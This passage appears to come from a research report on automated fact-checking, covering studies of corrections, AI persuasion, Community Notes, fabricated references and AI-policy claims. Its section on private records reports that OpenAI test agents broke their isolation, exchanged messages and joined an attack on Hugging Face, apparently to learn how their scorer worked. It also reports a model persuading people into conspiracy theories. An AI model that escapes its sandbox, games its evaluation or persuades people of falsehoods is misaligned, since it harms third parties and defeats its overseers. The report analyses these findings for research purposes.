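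Across these surveys and two in Canada, belief in the false claims fell by 0.09 to 0.24 standard deviations immediately after people read the articles. By the next survey, within weeks, the effect was no longer measurable. Reading the articles a second time didn't make it last longer. Any lasting effect in the American surveys was small, since the study was large enough to rule out one of more than about 0.08 standard deviations.

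The two studies measured different claims on different scales, so their disagreement has no single explanation. One possible explanation is that corrections about Covid-19 faced more competition, because people heard about it every day, often from politicians who contradicted the fact-checks, whereas many ordinary rumours have nobody repeating them. Nyhan describes the same pattern in the dispute over Barack Obama's birthplace. After Obama published his full birth certificate in April 2011, more Americans believed that he was born in the United States, but by 2012 belief had returned to its earlier level.

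In both the United States and Britain, the Covid-19 fact-checks worked better on supporters of the national leader than on opponents. In the American surveys, Donald Trump's supporters also initially believed more of the false claims, so there was more to correct. The people fact-checkers most want to reach are apparently not the hardest to persuade, at least for a few days.

Corrections often don't reach the people who read the false claim, though. In the weeks before the 2016 American election, only 3% of people who read a fact-checked article on an untrustworthy site also read the fact-check. Suppose a false article raises belief by 0.07 points and a correction lowers it by 0.59. If 3% of readers see the correction, average belief falls by less than 0.02 points, so most of the increase remains. The correction would have to reach 12% of readers to cancel it. These figures come from different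 studies and different kinds of claim, so the result is only illustrative. But it suggests that automation could help more by putting corrections next to claims than by making corrections more persuasive.

### Conversations with an AI system

Unlike a note under a post, which is the same for everyone, a chatbot can respond to a particular person's reasons. Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand tested this approach in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (2024). They recruited 2,190 Americans who believed a conspiracy theory and asked them to describe the theory and their evidence for it. GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model, then tried to change the minds of some of them in a three-round conversation, while a comparison group discussed something neutral.

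The conversations lowered belief in the chosen theory by about 20% on average, so someone who had been 80% sure would be about 64% sure afterward. About a quarter of participants fell below the midpoint of the scale. The effect had not shrunk when the researchers asked again two months later. A professional fact-checker examined 128 of the model's claims and judged 127 true, one misleading and none false.

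Follow-up experiments tested why the conversations worked. In *Just the Facts* (2025), the same researchers varied the model's instructions and found that it lost most of its effect when told to persuade without facts and evidence. In another 2025 experiment, Esther Boissin and colleagues told some of their 955 participants that they were talking to a human expert. The conversations worked about as well for them as for the other participants, which suggests that people respond more to the evidence than to the supposed neutrality of a machine.

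These experiments probably overstate what a chatbot would achieve in ordinary use. The researchers paid people to talk to the chatbot, and a committed believer may never start such a conversation. The theories also tended to be well known and widely rebutted in print, so the model could answer accurately from its training data. It would be less useful against new rumours, which are the hardest to check accurately.

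A less accurate checker can do harm. In *Fact-checking information from large language models can decrease headline discernment* (2024), Matthew DeVerna and colleagues showed 2,159 Americans 40 political headlines, half of them true. ChatGPT had labelled 90% of the false headlines as false. But it had labelled only 15% of the true ones as true and 20% as false, and had given an uncertain verdict on the rest.

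These AI checks did not significantly improve people's discernment, which is how much more they believe true statements than false ones, but checks written by humans did. The AI checks made people less likely to believe true headlines that ChatGPT had wrongly labeled false, and more likely to believe false headlines for which its verdict was uncertain. Among participants who could choose whether to see the AI checks, those who looked were more likely to believe false headlines but not true ones, though people who choose to look may differ from those who don't.

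ChatGPT has improved greatly since that test, and a system with web search would be unsure far less often. Renault and colleagues' later experiment, described earlier, found that Grok and Perplexity improved beliefs about as much as professional fact-checkers do. But people still can't easily tell when a checker is wrong, so a confident mistake will probably mislead them as much as it did in 2024. The result for "unsure" is more troubling because earlier sections suggested that checkers should admit uncertainty more often. Some readers evidently take "unsure" as a sign that a headline may be true, so the wording of that answer needs testing too.

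### Persuading people of falsehoods

A model that can talk people out of a conspiracy theory may also be able to talk them into one. Costello and colleagues tested this in *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026). In three experiments, 2,724 Americans discussed a theory they were unsure about with GPT-4o, which was instructed to argue either for or against it.

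GPT-4o with its safeguards removed raised belief in conspiracy theories about as effectively as it lowered it, and the standard version did much the same. People also rated the model that argued for the conspiracy theory more favourably and trusted AI more afterwards. A second, corrective conversation reversed the new beliefs. Telling GPT-4o to use only accurate information also greatly reduced its ability to promote the theories, which is the strongest evidence that truth has some advantage in these conversations. But that advantage depends on instructions written by whoever operates the model.

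Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues found something similar in a larger study, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI* (2025), which had 19 models discuss 707 political issues with almost 77,000 people in Britain. Models persuaded people most when they packed their answers with factual claims. The training and instructions that made them more persuasive also tended to make those claims less accurate. A developer who optimises a fact-checking model to change beliefs could therefore end up with one that invents evidence.

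In June 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues reported in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* that AI systems had beaten debate champions at persuasion and were nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. The models can apparently argue for almost any cause, so measuring how far a checker moves people's beliefs isn't enough to show that it helps them. Its developers also have to measure whether those beliefs moved towards the truth, including on claims where the checker was wrong.

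### Doubting what is true

People can err by rejecting true news as well as by believing false news. Pfänder and Altay (2025), in *Spotting false news and doubting true news*, combined 67 papers in which 194,438 people from 40 countries rated the accuracy of news items. People were good at telling true news from false, rating true news more than one standard deviation higher (d = 1.12). They were somewhat better at recognising false news than true news (d = 0.32).

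On a scale from 0 to 1, ratings averaged 0.36 for false news and 0.60 for true news. A perfect judge would give 0 and 1, so the error was slightly larger for true news (0.40) than for false news (0.36). People were much more sceptical of news that favoured the other political side, but their politics hardly affected how well they told true from false. Fact-checkers supplied the false items and probably chose some that were easy to recognise, so the results may overstate how well people spot subtler falsehoods.

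Fact-checks could make this scepticism worse. In *Prominent misinformation interventions reduce misperceptions but increase scepticism*, Hoes, Aitken and colleagues (2024) tested fact-checks, media-literacy tips and news coverage of misinformation with 6,127 people in the United States, Poland and Hong Kong. Participants saw two posts on a mock Facebook page, then rated two false statements and three true ones on a four-point scale.

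In the United States, a fact-check that named the politician or outlet responsible lowered belief in the false statements by 0.35 points and in the true ones by 0.11. The gap between true and false still widened, so the fact-check improved discernment. Whether it also made people's beliefs more accurate overall depends on how often they encounter falsehoods. If a share f of the claims a person meets is false, and the two effects apply to every claim, the average gain in accuracy is

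0.352f − 0.106(1 − f)

This is positive only when f is above about 23%. If 5% of the claims someone reads are false, the fact-check lowers their overall accuracy, because the loss on the true 95% is larger than the gain on the false 5%. Hoes and colleagues similarly argue that, since people meet far more reliable news than misinformation, a small rise in general distrust can outweigh a larger fall in false belief.

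That conclusion is less certain than the calculation suggests. A second kind of fact-check, which focused on the claim and named no culprit, lowered false belief by 0.37 points in the United States without a clear rise in scepticism. In Poland, only this second kind made people more sceptical. None of the effects in Hong Kong was statistically significant. In the American follow-up a week later, both the benefit and the harm had disappeared. Carey and colleagues also tested whether fact-checks reduced belief in true claims about Covid-19 and found a minimal effect in only one of their six survey waves.

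*Fact-check?* describes an experiment in which labelling some false headlines also made unlabelled ones seem more accurate. This supports the earlier suspicion that some readers take the lack of a label as approval.

One remedy is to confirm true claims, and *Fact-check?* cites research in which confirmations strengthened belief in accurate content. Human fact-checkers rarely publish confirmations because a newsroom with ten staff has little time for claims that turn out to be right. An automated checker has to investigate a claim to determine whether it is true, so it has already done the work for a confirmation and only needs to show it. Confirmations may also spread more easily. *Framing fact-checks as a “confirmation” increases engagement with corrections of misinformation* reports that people in four countries engaged more with fact-checks that confirmed accurate information than with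 ones that refuted a falsehood.

### What notes do to sharing

Researchers can use X's public data to study what people do, in addition to asking them what they think in survey experiments. Miller and colleagues cite two studies of X's Community Notes. Isaac Slaughter and colleagues found that reposts fell by 46% after a note appeared, and Yuwei Chuai and colleagues found that notes reduced the spread of misleading posts by 62% on average.

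Neither group could assign notes at random, so each had to estimate how far a post would have spread without one. Slaughter and colleagues followed about 40,000 posts on which contributors had proposed notes, and compared each post that received a visible note with posts that had previously spread in a similar way. Chuai and colleagues analysed more than 230,000 chains of reposts and compared how posts spread before and after a note appeared. Both methods can go wrong if something else happened at about the same time as the note, such as a television report debunking the story. Still, both studies found large effects in the same direction.

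The figure of 46% covers only the reposts that came after the note. Over a post's whole life, Slaughter and colleagues estimated that notes prevented between 11% and 12% of reposts, because most of the sharing had already happened. The two figures imply how late the notes were:

reduction over the whole life = reduction after the note × share of reposts still to come

Notes reduced later reposts by 46% but total reposts by only 11.5%, a quarter as much, so roughly three-quarters of the reposts that would have occurred came before the typical note. If notes had appeared when half of the reposts were still to come, the same 46% reduction would have prevented 23% of all reposts. Views fell less, by about 14% after the note and 6% over the post's life, so most people who would have seen the post still saw it, though later viewers saw it with the note attached.

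Chuai and colleagues also concluded that notes might be too slow for the early stage, when posts spread fastest. In an earlier study of the period when X opened Community Notes to all users, they found no significant fall in engagement with misleading posts. Both findings can be true because notes can work well on the posts that get them while most misleading posts never get one. AI writers could add notes sooner and to more posts, but the published estimates of 46% and 62% come from notes written before AI writers joined the programme. The effect may not stay the same if notes become so common that people stop noticing them.

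Notes also affect the person who posted. Chuai and colleagues found that a note increased the odds that the author would delete a misleading post by 103%. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. When deletion is rare, the increase is small in absolute terms. If 5% of authors would have deleted the post anyway, about 10% would delete it after a note.

### Votes and policy views

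Correcting a politician's statement does little to change how people feel about the politician. In *Taking Fact-Checks Literally But Not Seriously?* (2020), Nyhan, Porter, Reifler and Wood describe testing fact-checks of two of Donald Trump's statements during the 2016 American campaign, one about crime from his convention speech and one from a debate. The fact-checks made people's beliefs more accurate, including those of Trump's supporters, but had no measurable effect on how people rated him.

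Oscar Barrera and colleagues found something similar in France in *Facts, alternative facts, and fact checking in times of post-truth politics* (2020). They showed 2,480 voters misleading statements about refugees by the far-right candidate Marine Le Pen, official figures on the same subject, both, or neither. Her statements were highly persuasive. Adding the official figures improved people's knowledge but did not undo her gain in support or change their views on policy. The figures alone didn't reduce her support either. The researchers think that fact-checking drew attention to immigration, Le Pen's strongest subject, which would mean that even an accurate check can help the person it corrects.

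These effects may be weak partly because most experiments correct a single statement, and voters already expect politicians to say some false things. In an Australian study with 370 participants, Michael Aird and colleagues showed people several fact-checked statements by the same politician. Participants' support for the politician fell when false statements clearly outnumbered true ones, but not when there were equal numbers of each. This favours the reliability scores that Forethought proposes over one-off checks. However, some of the same researchers later tested supporters of Trump and of Bernie Sanders, a left-wing senator, and found that even a long list of false statements reduced support only very slightly.

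Policy views respond more often, though not reliably. Nyhan and Reifler describe earlier experiments with mixed results. When researchers gave people in Illinois facts about welfare by telephone, their opinions on welfare policy didn't change. But when college students guessed how much of the national budget went on welfare and then immediately learned the true figure, their opinions did change. Correct figures also changed Americans' views on crime, foreign aid and school spending, but correcting overestimates of the number of immigrants had little effect on attitudes towards immigration. The students' opinions may have changed because they could compare their own guess directly with the answer, and an interactive checker could easily offer that comparison.

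People can also accept a fact but interpret it to fit their existing views. Someone who learns that the economy is worse than they thought may blame the other party. *Is Resistance Futile*, a review of research on corrections, finds only "limited evidence" that more accurate beliefs change preferences or behaviour. This is partly reasonable, because a vote depends on many things and one corrected statistic should rarely decide it.

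### Do politicians become more careful?

Politicians may fear fact-checks more than voters' behaviour justifies. In the months before the 2012 American elections, Nyhan and Reifler ran a field experiment with 1,169 state legislators in nine states where PolitiFact had a local partner. They sent some legislators letters warning that fact-checkers were active in their state and that a bad rating could damage their reputation and chances of re-election. The others received a neutral letter or none.

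*The Effect of Fact-Checking on Elites* (2015) reported that about 1% of the legislators who were sent a warning letter later received a negative rating or had their accuracy questioned in public, compared with just under 3% of the others. The relative reduction is large, but about 390 legislators received the letter, so it amounts to six or seven fewer cases. The measure also covers only falsehoods that someone noticed. As an earlier section showed, fact-checkers ignore nearly all state legislators, and those who received the letter may have said less in public or chosen their words more carefully.

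A later experiment in Italy supports both explanations. For *Fact-checking Politicians* (2022), Andrea Mattozzi, Samuel Nocito and Francesco Sobbrio worked with an Italian fact-checking company and randomly varied which members of parliament had their false statements checked. Politicians made fewer incorrect statements after a check found one of their statements false, and the effect lasted at least eight weeks. But they also became less likely to make statements that could be fact-checked.

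Evidence from real politicians therefore gives some support to the argument that making claims easier to check rewards honesty. It also suggests that politicians can avoid being checked by being vague, so checking must also discourage vagueness for the argument to hold. A politician who stops saying that crime has doubled and starts saying that the streets don't feel safe is harder to refute but no more informative. An automated checker could report how often a speaker makes checkable claims, but nobody has shown that voters would punish vagueness.

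### Officials and experts

Almost all the experiments on corrections test members of the public, who have little reason to get a survey question right. Officials make decisions that affect other people, so they might take evidence more seriously, but they might also be better at explaining it away.

Experiments on whether policymakers follow evidence have had mixed results. In *Do Policymakers Listen to Experts?* (2022), Nathan Lee gave American state and local policymakers expert findings on three disputed policies. They changed their beliefs and policy preferences in the direction of the evidence, whether or not it suited their party. But when Martin Baekgaard and colleagues (2019) asked 954 Danish politicians to interpret information about public services, the politicians' existing attitudes biased their answers, and more evidence made the bias stronger. The Americans received a conclusion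 from experts, while the Danes had to work out from figures which service performed better, which left more room for interpretation. A short, sourced verdict may therefore suit officials better than a collection of passages, provided that they trust whoever wrote it.

The clearest evidence that information changes official decisions comes from Brazil, where Jonas Hjort and colleagues worked with officials from 2,150 municipalities for *How Research Affects Policy* (2021). Some mayors attended a session on research showing that reminder letters make people more likely to pay their taxes, and their municipalities were 10 percentage points more likely to adopt such letters. The policy was cheap, uncontroversial and within the mayor's power, so this is close to the best case for information changing policy.

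Experts and officials also misread uncertainty. Eva Vivalt and Aidan Coville (2023) gave policymakers, development workers and researchers results from evaluations of aid programmes. Participants changed their minds more in response to good news than to bad, and paid too little attention to how precise each estimate was. None of these experiments on officials used an automated claim-checker. A first test could give officials the same briefing with and without a checker, and measure whether they revise their decision when the checker finds a serious error and keep it when the checker is wrong.

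## Which decisions about AI risk depend on claims that can be checked?

A small number of people, such as the heads of AI companies and senior officials, make most of the decisions that affect AI risk. In a 2024 essay for Forethought, Lukas Finnveden attributes most of the risk of an AI takeover to their "unforced errors", since the vast majority of powerful people don't want a takeover. He thinks the same of human extinction, and strongly suspects that the people who don't want it could stop the few who do.

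His estimate that well-calibrated beliefs would more than halve the risk of takeover is one person's judgement, and no experiment could test it directly. Competition may matter as much as ignorance. A chief executive may judge the risk correctly and still press ahead because a rival would anyway. In that case, better beliefs would help only by making it easier for rivals to agree on limits.

Even if Finnveden is right, a claim-checker can't correct the belief that matters most, that the chance of an AI takeover is negligible, because it is a forecast and no document could refute it. Forethought also writes of errors made "through lack of information or understanding", and a checker mainly supplies information. But people base such a forecast on smaller beliefs. An official might think that today's models fail at simple puzzles, that companies will stop if their safeguards fall short, and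 that AI agents stay inside their test environments. By autumn 2026 there was evidence on each of these claims, and what a checker can do depends on where that evidence is.

### Claims that public documents settle

The belief about puzzles was nearly right in March 2026, when the best AI model scored about 0.5% on ARC-AGI-3, a test made of interactive environments, all of which humans can solve. In September, OpenAI announced that its new flagship model, GPT-6 Astra, "saturates" the test, meaning that it has almost no room left to improve its score. The same day, ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, reported in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026) that Astra scored 62.7% with the foundation's standard harness, the software that connects a model to the test, and 99.9% with a harness that uses features OpenAI designed for managing the model's context.

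A checker should report both scores, because a verdict of "supported" or "refuted" would hide one of them. The standard score is fairer for comparing companies, while the higher score is better evidence of what Astra can do with good supporting software. Either score refutes the official's belief, which was six months out of date. Correcting outdated beliefs may be the most useful thing a checker can do in a field that changes this fast.

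Public documents can also show what a company has promised. A new version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which sets out its safety commitments, took effect on 24 February 2026 and dropped the pledge to pause development without adequate safeguards. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that, under the new version, Anthropic would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. By comparing the two versions, a checker can show the official that the belief about companies stopping matched Anthropic's stated policy in January but no longer did in March.

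It is harder to settle whether Anthropic kept its pledge. The company changed the text openly, which some people will call breaking a promise and others revising a policy. Outsiders also couldn't fully judge whether the safeguards were adequate while the pledge was in force. Readers can confirm from the documents only what Anthropic promised and when it withdrew the promise.

### Claims that depend on private records

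In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Hugging Face disclosed the attack on 16 July, but detailed accounts appeared only on 26 August, when OpenAI and two outside organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published reports. METR, which evaluates AI systems, found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them had joined the attack.

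For those six weeks, a checker could have confirmed that the attack happened, but the right verdict on most claims about how the agents had behaved was "not enough information", which current systems rarely get right. After the reports came out, a checker could easily have refuted the claim that 1,200 agents attacked Hugging Face. But it can't read the logs, so it has to rely on METR's interpretation of them, such as its judgment that the agents were mainly trying to find out how the evaluation's scorer worked, not to steal the answers. Earlier disclosure would help more with claims like these than better software would.

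### Claims that need a proof, a deadline or a definition

Mathematics can be checked unusually strictly. In October 2026, OpenAI published 722 manuscripts by an unreleased model, many of them with proofs in Lean, a programming language for mathematics. Lean accepts a proof only if every step follows from the previous ones by fixed rules, and anyone can rerun the check. A person still has to confirm that the formal statement matches the theorem in the manuscript, because Lean would also accept a proof of a weaker result. OpenAI warned that results without a formal proof could contain errors, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI publishes 722 maths papers written by a model it has not released* (2026). Mathematicians have to read those results themselves. Even if every proof were valid, an official still wouldn't know how soon such models could do AI research without people, which matters more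 for judging the risk.

Forecasts about AI can't be checked until they fall due. *AI 2027*, a scenario from April 2025, described a fictional company that by late 2025 had trained a model that was "great at helping with AI research". The cognitive scientist Gary Marcus, in *The "AI 2027" Scenario*, found some of the prediction plausible but seriously doubted that models would be great at this by the end of the year. The deadline has passed without settling the dispute, because "great" has no agreed measure. A checker could have pointed this out in 2025 and asked for one, such as the share of a researcher's week-long tasks that a model can finish. Before a forecast falls due, a checker can test the facts behind it and record its exact wording and date.

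Whether artificial general intelligence (AGI) has arrived depends on what the term means. In a 2026 survey, the Forecasting Research Institute used a demanding definition that requires a system to outperform a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation. ARC Prize said it was not claiming that Astra is AGI, and Marcus disputed that it is. A checker can test a system against a stated definition or list the definitions the system meets. Choosing a definition for a law involves value judgments, because a stricter one delays any duties the law attaches to AGI.

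A rough calculation shows how these limits affect Finnveden's argument. Suppose that well-calibrated beliefs would halve the risk of takeover, and that a tenth of the error in people's beliefs comes from false claims that public evidence could settle. If corrections reached and persuaded a fifth of the people who matter, the risk would fall by

0.5 × 0.1 × 0.2 = 1% of its original size

A 10% risk would become 9.9%. The tenth and the fifth are invented, and the effects may not simply multiply. A cheap tool that achieved even this reduction would be worth having. The calculation also leaves out the possibility that speakers will take more care if they expect someone to check what they say.

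### Scoring companies and commentators

Forethought has sketched a reliability tracker meant to influence speakers in this way. It would collect a company's or commentator's public statements in a database, draw a sample, record the date of each statement and label it as a factual claim, a prediction or a promise. It would then rate each type separately and let readers inspect the judgements behind the ratings.

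The ratings have to be separate because a company could be accurate about its benchmark scores, too optimistic about release dates and unreliable on safety commitments. A single average would hide these differences. The tracker could also show patterns by topic, such as a commentator who is reliable on computer chips but not on legislation.

Forethought estimates that a track record needs hundreds to tens of thousands of statements, and that assessing one speaker would cost between a few cents and hundreds of dollars. Sampling reduces the cost but makes the ratings less precise. If 90 of 100 sampled statements are accurate, the margin of error is about six percentage points. A tracker would need about 660 statements from each speaker to tell one who is right 90% of the time from one who is right 93% of the time. Predictions are scarcer. If seven of a chief executive's ten predictions came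 true, the margin would be about 28 points, so most rankings of forecasters on such short records would largely reflect luck.

The checker's mistakes also distort the ratings. Suppose it judges 90% of true statements and 90% of false ones correctly. A speaker who is right 95% of the time would score 86%, and one who is right 85% of the time would score 78%. Both look less accurate than they are, and the gap between them shrinks from ten points to eight. Their order stays the same as long as the checker has the same error rates for both speakers.

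Forethought scores a vague statement by averaging over its plausible readings, weighted by how likely each one is. OpenAI's "saturates" claim is true if it refers to the best score with any harness and false if it refers to the score with the standard one. If the two readings are equally likely, the claim scores 0.5, and if 80% of readers would take it in the first sense, it scores 0.8. A developer could estimate these weights by asking a sample of readers how they understood the claim. A vague statement scores worse than a precise true one but better than a plain falsehood, so a company with bad news would still have a reason to be vague.

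A tracker could also reward dullness. If the score is the share of statements that are true, a company can raise it by publishing more about its office addresses. Forethought suggests recording who makes interesting claims as well, and ranking speakers on reliability and novelty together. For predictions, a tracker could compare the speaker with other forecasters. If p is the speaker's probability, q is the consensus probability, and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't, then

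credit = (q − o)² − (p − o)²

Suppose the consensus gives a bill a 50% chance of passing and a commentator says 90%. The commentator scores 0.24 if it passes and -0.56 if it fails. Someone who repeats the consensus always scores zero. This scoring method works only for predictions that have a stated probability and a consensus to compare it with, and many public predictions have neither.

Promises are hard to track when companies can withdraw them, as Anthropic's policy illustrates. A tracker with only the labels "kept" and "broken" would have to count a withdrawn promise as one or the other. A third label, "withdrawn", that includes the date would be fairer, and it would also show which companies withdraw promises shortly before they become hard to keep.

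The hardest problem is that a tracker can score only the statements it can check. An AI company's statements about published benchmarks are easy to check and to get right, but statements about what happened in its internal tests are often hard to check and to get right. A company could earn an excellent rating for its benchmark claims while misleading people about its internal tests. The tracker would have to show how many statements it couldn't check, and on which subjects.

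Some companies and commentators with poor records may sue. Forethought suggests publishing the method and making clear that the tracker only reports what the method produces. In his essay, Finnveden expects people to welcome a new way of finding the truth while they still think it will support their views, and to oppose it once they learn that it won't. That is a reason to begin early, since AI companies would be more likely to accept a scoring method before anyone has published their scores.

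### Checking the references

A tracker's verdicts are most reliable on simple facts, such as whether a cited work exists. Several groups have checked references on a large scale, often in AI research, which is part of the evidence for AI policy.

Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, used software to search bibliographic databases for the titles of 111 million references in 2.5 million papers from four large collections. Typing errors and gaps in the databases had always left some titles unmatched, but the rate was stable until late 2022 and then rose sharply. The researchers attributed only the excess over the old rate to fabrication by language models. By August 2025 the excess was 0.39% of references on the preprint server arXiv and 1.91% on SSRN, which hosts papers in social science and law. Assuming the trend continued after August, they estimated 146,932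 fabricated references for the whole of 2025.

This method can't identify which references are fabricated, and any other cause of unmatched titles that began in 2023 would inflate the estimate. But fields that used language models more, as judged from the wording of abstracts, also had more unmatched references. An estimated 78.8% of the fabricated references got past arXiv's moderators, and 85.3% of those the researchers traced from biology preprints remained in the published papers.

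Identifying individual fakes is harder, as three smaller audits show.

| Audit | What it covered | Flagged by software | Judged not to exist |
|---|---|---|---|
| Xu and colleagues | 2.2 million references in AI and computer security papers, 2020–2025 | 2,530 references | 739 (29%) |
| Sakai and colleagues | 17,842 papers on language technology, 2024–2025 | 2,950 papers | 295 papers with at least one (10%) |
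| İlter | 5,514 references in 50 surveys of AI research | 939 references | 48 (5%) |

For the audit in *GhostCite* (Xu, Qiu and colleagues, 2026), 16 people spent about a month checking the flagged references by hand. Only about one reference in 3,000 was invalid, so even software that was rarely wrong produced more false alarms than correct flags, as the earlier formula for flags predicts. The share of papers with an invalid reference rose from an average of 0.89% in 2020–2024 to 1.61% in 2025. In a survey by the same researchers, 76.7% of reviewers said they did not check references thoroughly.

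Sakai, Kamigaito and Watanabe (2026), in *HalluCitation Matters*, found fabricated references in 20 papers from 2024 and 275 from 2025 at three conferences. Of the papers with four or more flagged references, 77% contained a real fabrication, but these made up only a fifth of all the affected papers, so a threshold that strict would miss most of them. The researchers oppose automatic penalties, partly because an author may have copied a fake reference from another source in good faith.

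The third audit shows how a careless figure can spread a false alarm. İlter (2026), in *The 17% Gap*, reported that 17% of references in surveys of AI research could not be traced, and concluded that nearly one in five "leads nowhere". But by İlter's own breakdown, 78.5% of these were real papers whose details the software had garbled when it read the PDF files. Another 16.4% had broken identifiers. Only 48 of the 5,514 references, or 0.9%, looked like pure inventions, and a program made that judgement too. A later version has the title *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?*

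Companies that sell detection software have an incentive to report many fabrications. *Compound Deception in Elite Peer Review* (2026) classifies 100 fabricated references in 53 papers that NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, accepted in 2025. The references appear to have been found by GPTZero, which sells such software. Another AI conference, ICLR, then hired GPTZero to check its submissions, according to Fortune (2026). Many checking systems are proprietary, so outsiders can't reproduce their results, according to *CiteAudit* (2026). In this case, though, researchers found a higher rate than the company did. According to *Instrument Effects in Language-Model Honesty Evaluation* (2026), they reported at least two probable fabrications in about one in twenty papers from NeurIPS and a security conference, while 53 papers would be about one in a hundred of those NeurIPS accepted. The higher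 figure comes from automated checks, which the other audits give reason to treat with caution.

The blog post *Machine learning research is not serious research* (2026) quotes a reply from NeurIPS that wrong references do not necessarily invalidate a paper. NeurIPS gave the example of an author who asks a language model to format a half-remembered reference. The point is fair, and it limits how much reference audits can help with decisions about risk, because removing a fake reference seldom changes a paper's conclusion.

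A real reference that doesn't support the sentence citing it can do more harm than an invented one. *Understanding before verifying* (2026) distinguishes sources that are unrelated, discuss the topic but not the claim, give different figures, contradict the claim, or support only a weaker version of it. Papers written by AI research agents have a similar problem with numbers. In *Beyond fabrication* (2026), annotators found 53 unsupported claims in such papers. In 47 of these, the number was in the agent's files but belonged to a different experiment, measure or run, so a program that only searched the files for the number would have passed them.

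References also cover only some of the claims that matter to officials. *Evidence for studying interactions between science and policy* (2026), which looks at policy documents on all subjects, notes that government documents are less likely than others to cite academic research. A checker reading government documents therefore often has to find its own evidence.

The usual test collections, such as FEVER and AVeriTeC, provide little evidence of how well automated fact-checking would work for AI policy, because neither focuses on that subject. *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports* (Yoo, 2026) comes closer, though it examined written reports and not verdicts. A language model wrote 600 reports on 60 cases from AGORA, a collection of AI laws and policies, and had to cite evidence for its interpretation of each passage. Some reports drew on the passage itself and others on data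 from inside the model. In one condition, Yoo kept the format of the evidence but replaced its content with unrelated material. The reports could still sound plausible while citing it. A reader who checked only that each sentence had a citation would have been misled, so a checker for policy documents has to test whether the evidence is relevant.

### False premises in AI policy

Simple factual errors get into AI policy, including errors that easy checks would have caught. Claim-checkers could therefore be useful even if the beliefs that matter most are forecasts, or depend on private records and definitions.

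South Africa's cabinet approved a draft national AI policy in spring 2026, and the government published it on 10 April for two months of public comment, according to African News Agency's *Malatsi withdraws draft AI policy over fictitious sources* (2026). Journalists then questioned some of its academic references. UNN's *South Africa withdrew its AI policy* reports that at least six of the 67 were fabricated by AI. The minister, Solly Malatsi, withdrew the draft about two weeks after publication and said the failure had "compromised the integrity and credibility" of the policy, according to Reuters.

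Russinovich (2026), in *Phantom References*, puts the cost of auditing a research paper's references at about four cents and offers the software free. Even at a hundred times that price, checking the policy document would have cost far less than withdrawing a national policy. But a fictitious source doesn't prove that the sentence it supports is false, so the case is better evidence that nobody checked the document than that ministers believed something untrue.

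In 2023, Tucker Hamilton, a colonel in the US Air Force, told a conference in London that an AI-controlled drone had killed its operator in a simulated test because the operator kept stopping it from attacking its target. News organisations around the world repeated the story. Hamilton then said that he had misspoken, and that the story was a thought experiment the Air Force had never simulated.

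The same year, the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz gave written evidence to a House of Lords committee on large language models. It claimed that recent advances had solved the "black box" problem, which is that people can't see how a model reaches its conclusions. The published research didn't support this, because researchers could explain only small parts of what a large model computes.

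A claim-checker would probably have done better on the second claim than on the first. Many research papers describe how little anyone understood about large models, so a checker could have refuted the firm's claim before the committee read it. For the drone story, a search would have returned dozens of articles that all relied on one speech. A checker that counted them as separate sources would have answered "supported". One that traced them to that speech would have found no report of any test and should have answered "not enough information" until Hamilton corrected himself.

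The drone story made AI look more dangerous than the evidence showed, while the claim about the black box made it look safer. Finnveden worries mainly about people who underestimate the risk, but an accurate checker would correct both kinds of error. Officials would have good reason to distrust a checker that always made them more worried, or always made them less worried.

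## Would forecasting or research-synthesis tools help more?

If the beliefs that matter most about AI risk are forecasts, a funder might do more good with forecasting tools than with claim-checkers. An AI forecaster reads news and data and estimates the probability of a future event. A research-synthesis tool searches for studies on a question and summarizes them with citations. Companies already sell both kinds of tool, which compete with claim-checkers for money and engineers.

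### Choosing what to accelerate

A funder can compare the three kinds of tool on five criteria, including relevance to decisions about AI risk and the feedback signal, meaning the evidence developers use to judge whether the tool is getting better. Forethought attributes part of the success of AI coding agents to clear feedback, because developers can easily check whether a program works.

When comparing tools, people most often forget to ask whether a tool will arrive without help. In his 2024 essay for Forethought, Finnveden describes two ways early work can become worthless. More computing power may solve the problem by default, since methods that exploit it have tended to beat methods that build in human knowledge, a pattern AI researchers call "the bitter lesson". Or companies with far more money may do the same work, as they already do to make AI systems better at long tasks. He recommends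 working on problems that neither will solve, such as finding out which kinds of argument lead people towards the truth on questions that are hard to verify.

The remaining criteria are whether the right people will use the tool, and how much harm it could do if it goes wrong.

A funder's answers will change over time. According to Forethought, the main obstacle two years ago was the weakness of AI models, but now it is often a lack of development effort. Forethought is fairly confident that several very useful tools could be built with today's models but haven't been. Once AI can do most of the development work given enough computing power, the main constraints will be computing power, users' trust and a way of telling whether a tool is right. If so, funding for engineering matters most now, though some other work will keep its value. For example, someone who wants to automate a kind of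 research later could start recording researchers' discussions today, since AI won't be able to recover conversations that nobody recorded.

| Criterion | Claim-checkers | Forecasters | Research-synthesis tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevance to AI-risk decisions | Moderate, since they correct facts behind the main beliefs | High in principle, since the main beliefs are forecasts | Moderate to high, since they collect evidence for almost any decision |
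| Feedback signal | Human verdicts, some of them wrong | Real events, but only for questions that resolve soon | Good for citations, poor for conclusions |
| Arriving anyway? | Yes for references and chatbots' answers, less so for powerful people's claims | Mostly yes | Mostly yes for science and medicine, less so for strategy |
| Adoption | Weak without a platform's help | Growing, with paying customers | Strong, because chatbots already do it |
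| Harm if it goes wrong | Trust lock-in | False confidence about the distant future, and an advantage for whoever has the best system | Persuasive conclusions that nobody recognises as wrong |

People could dispute most of these entries. The forecasters' high score for relevance is the most doubtful, because it depends on whether they can predict the events that matter for AI risk.

### AI forecasters against the best people

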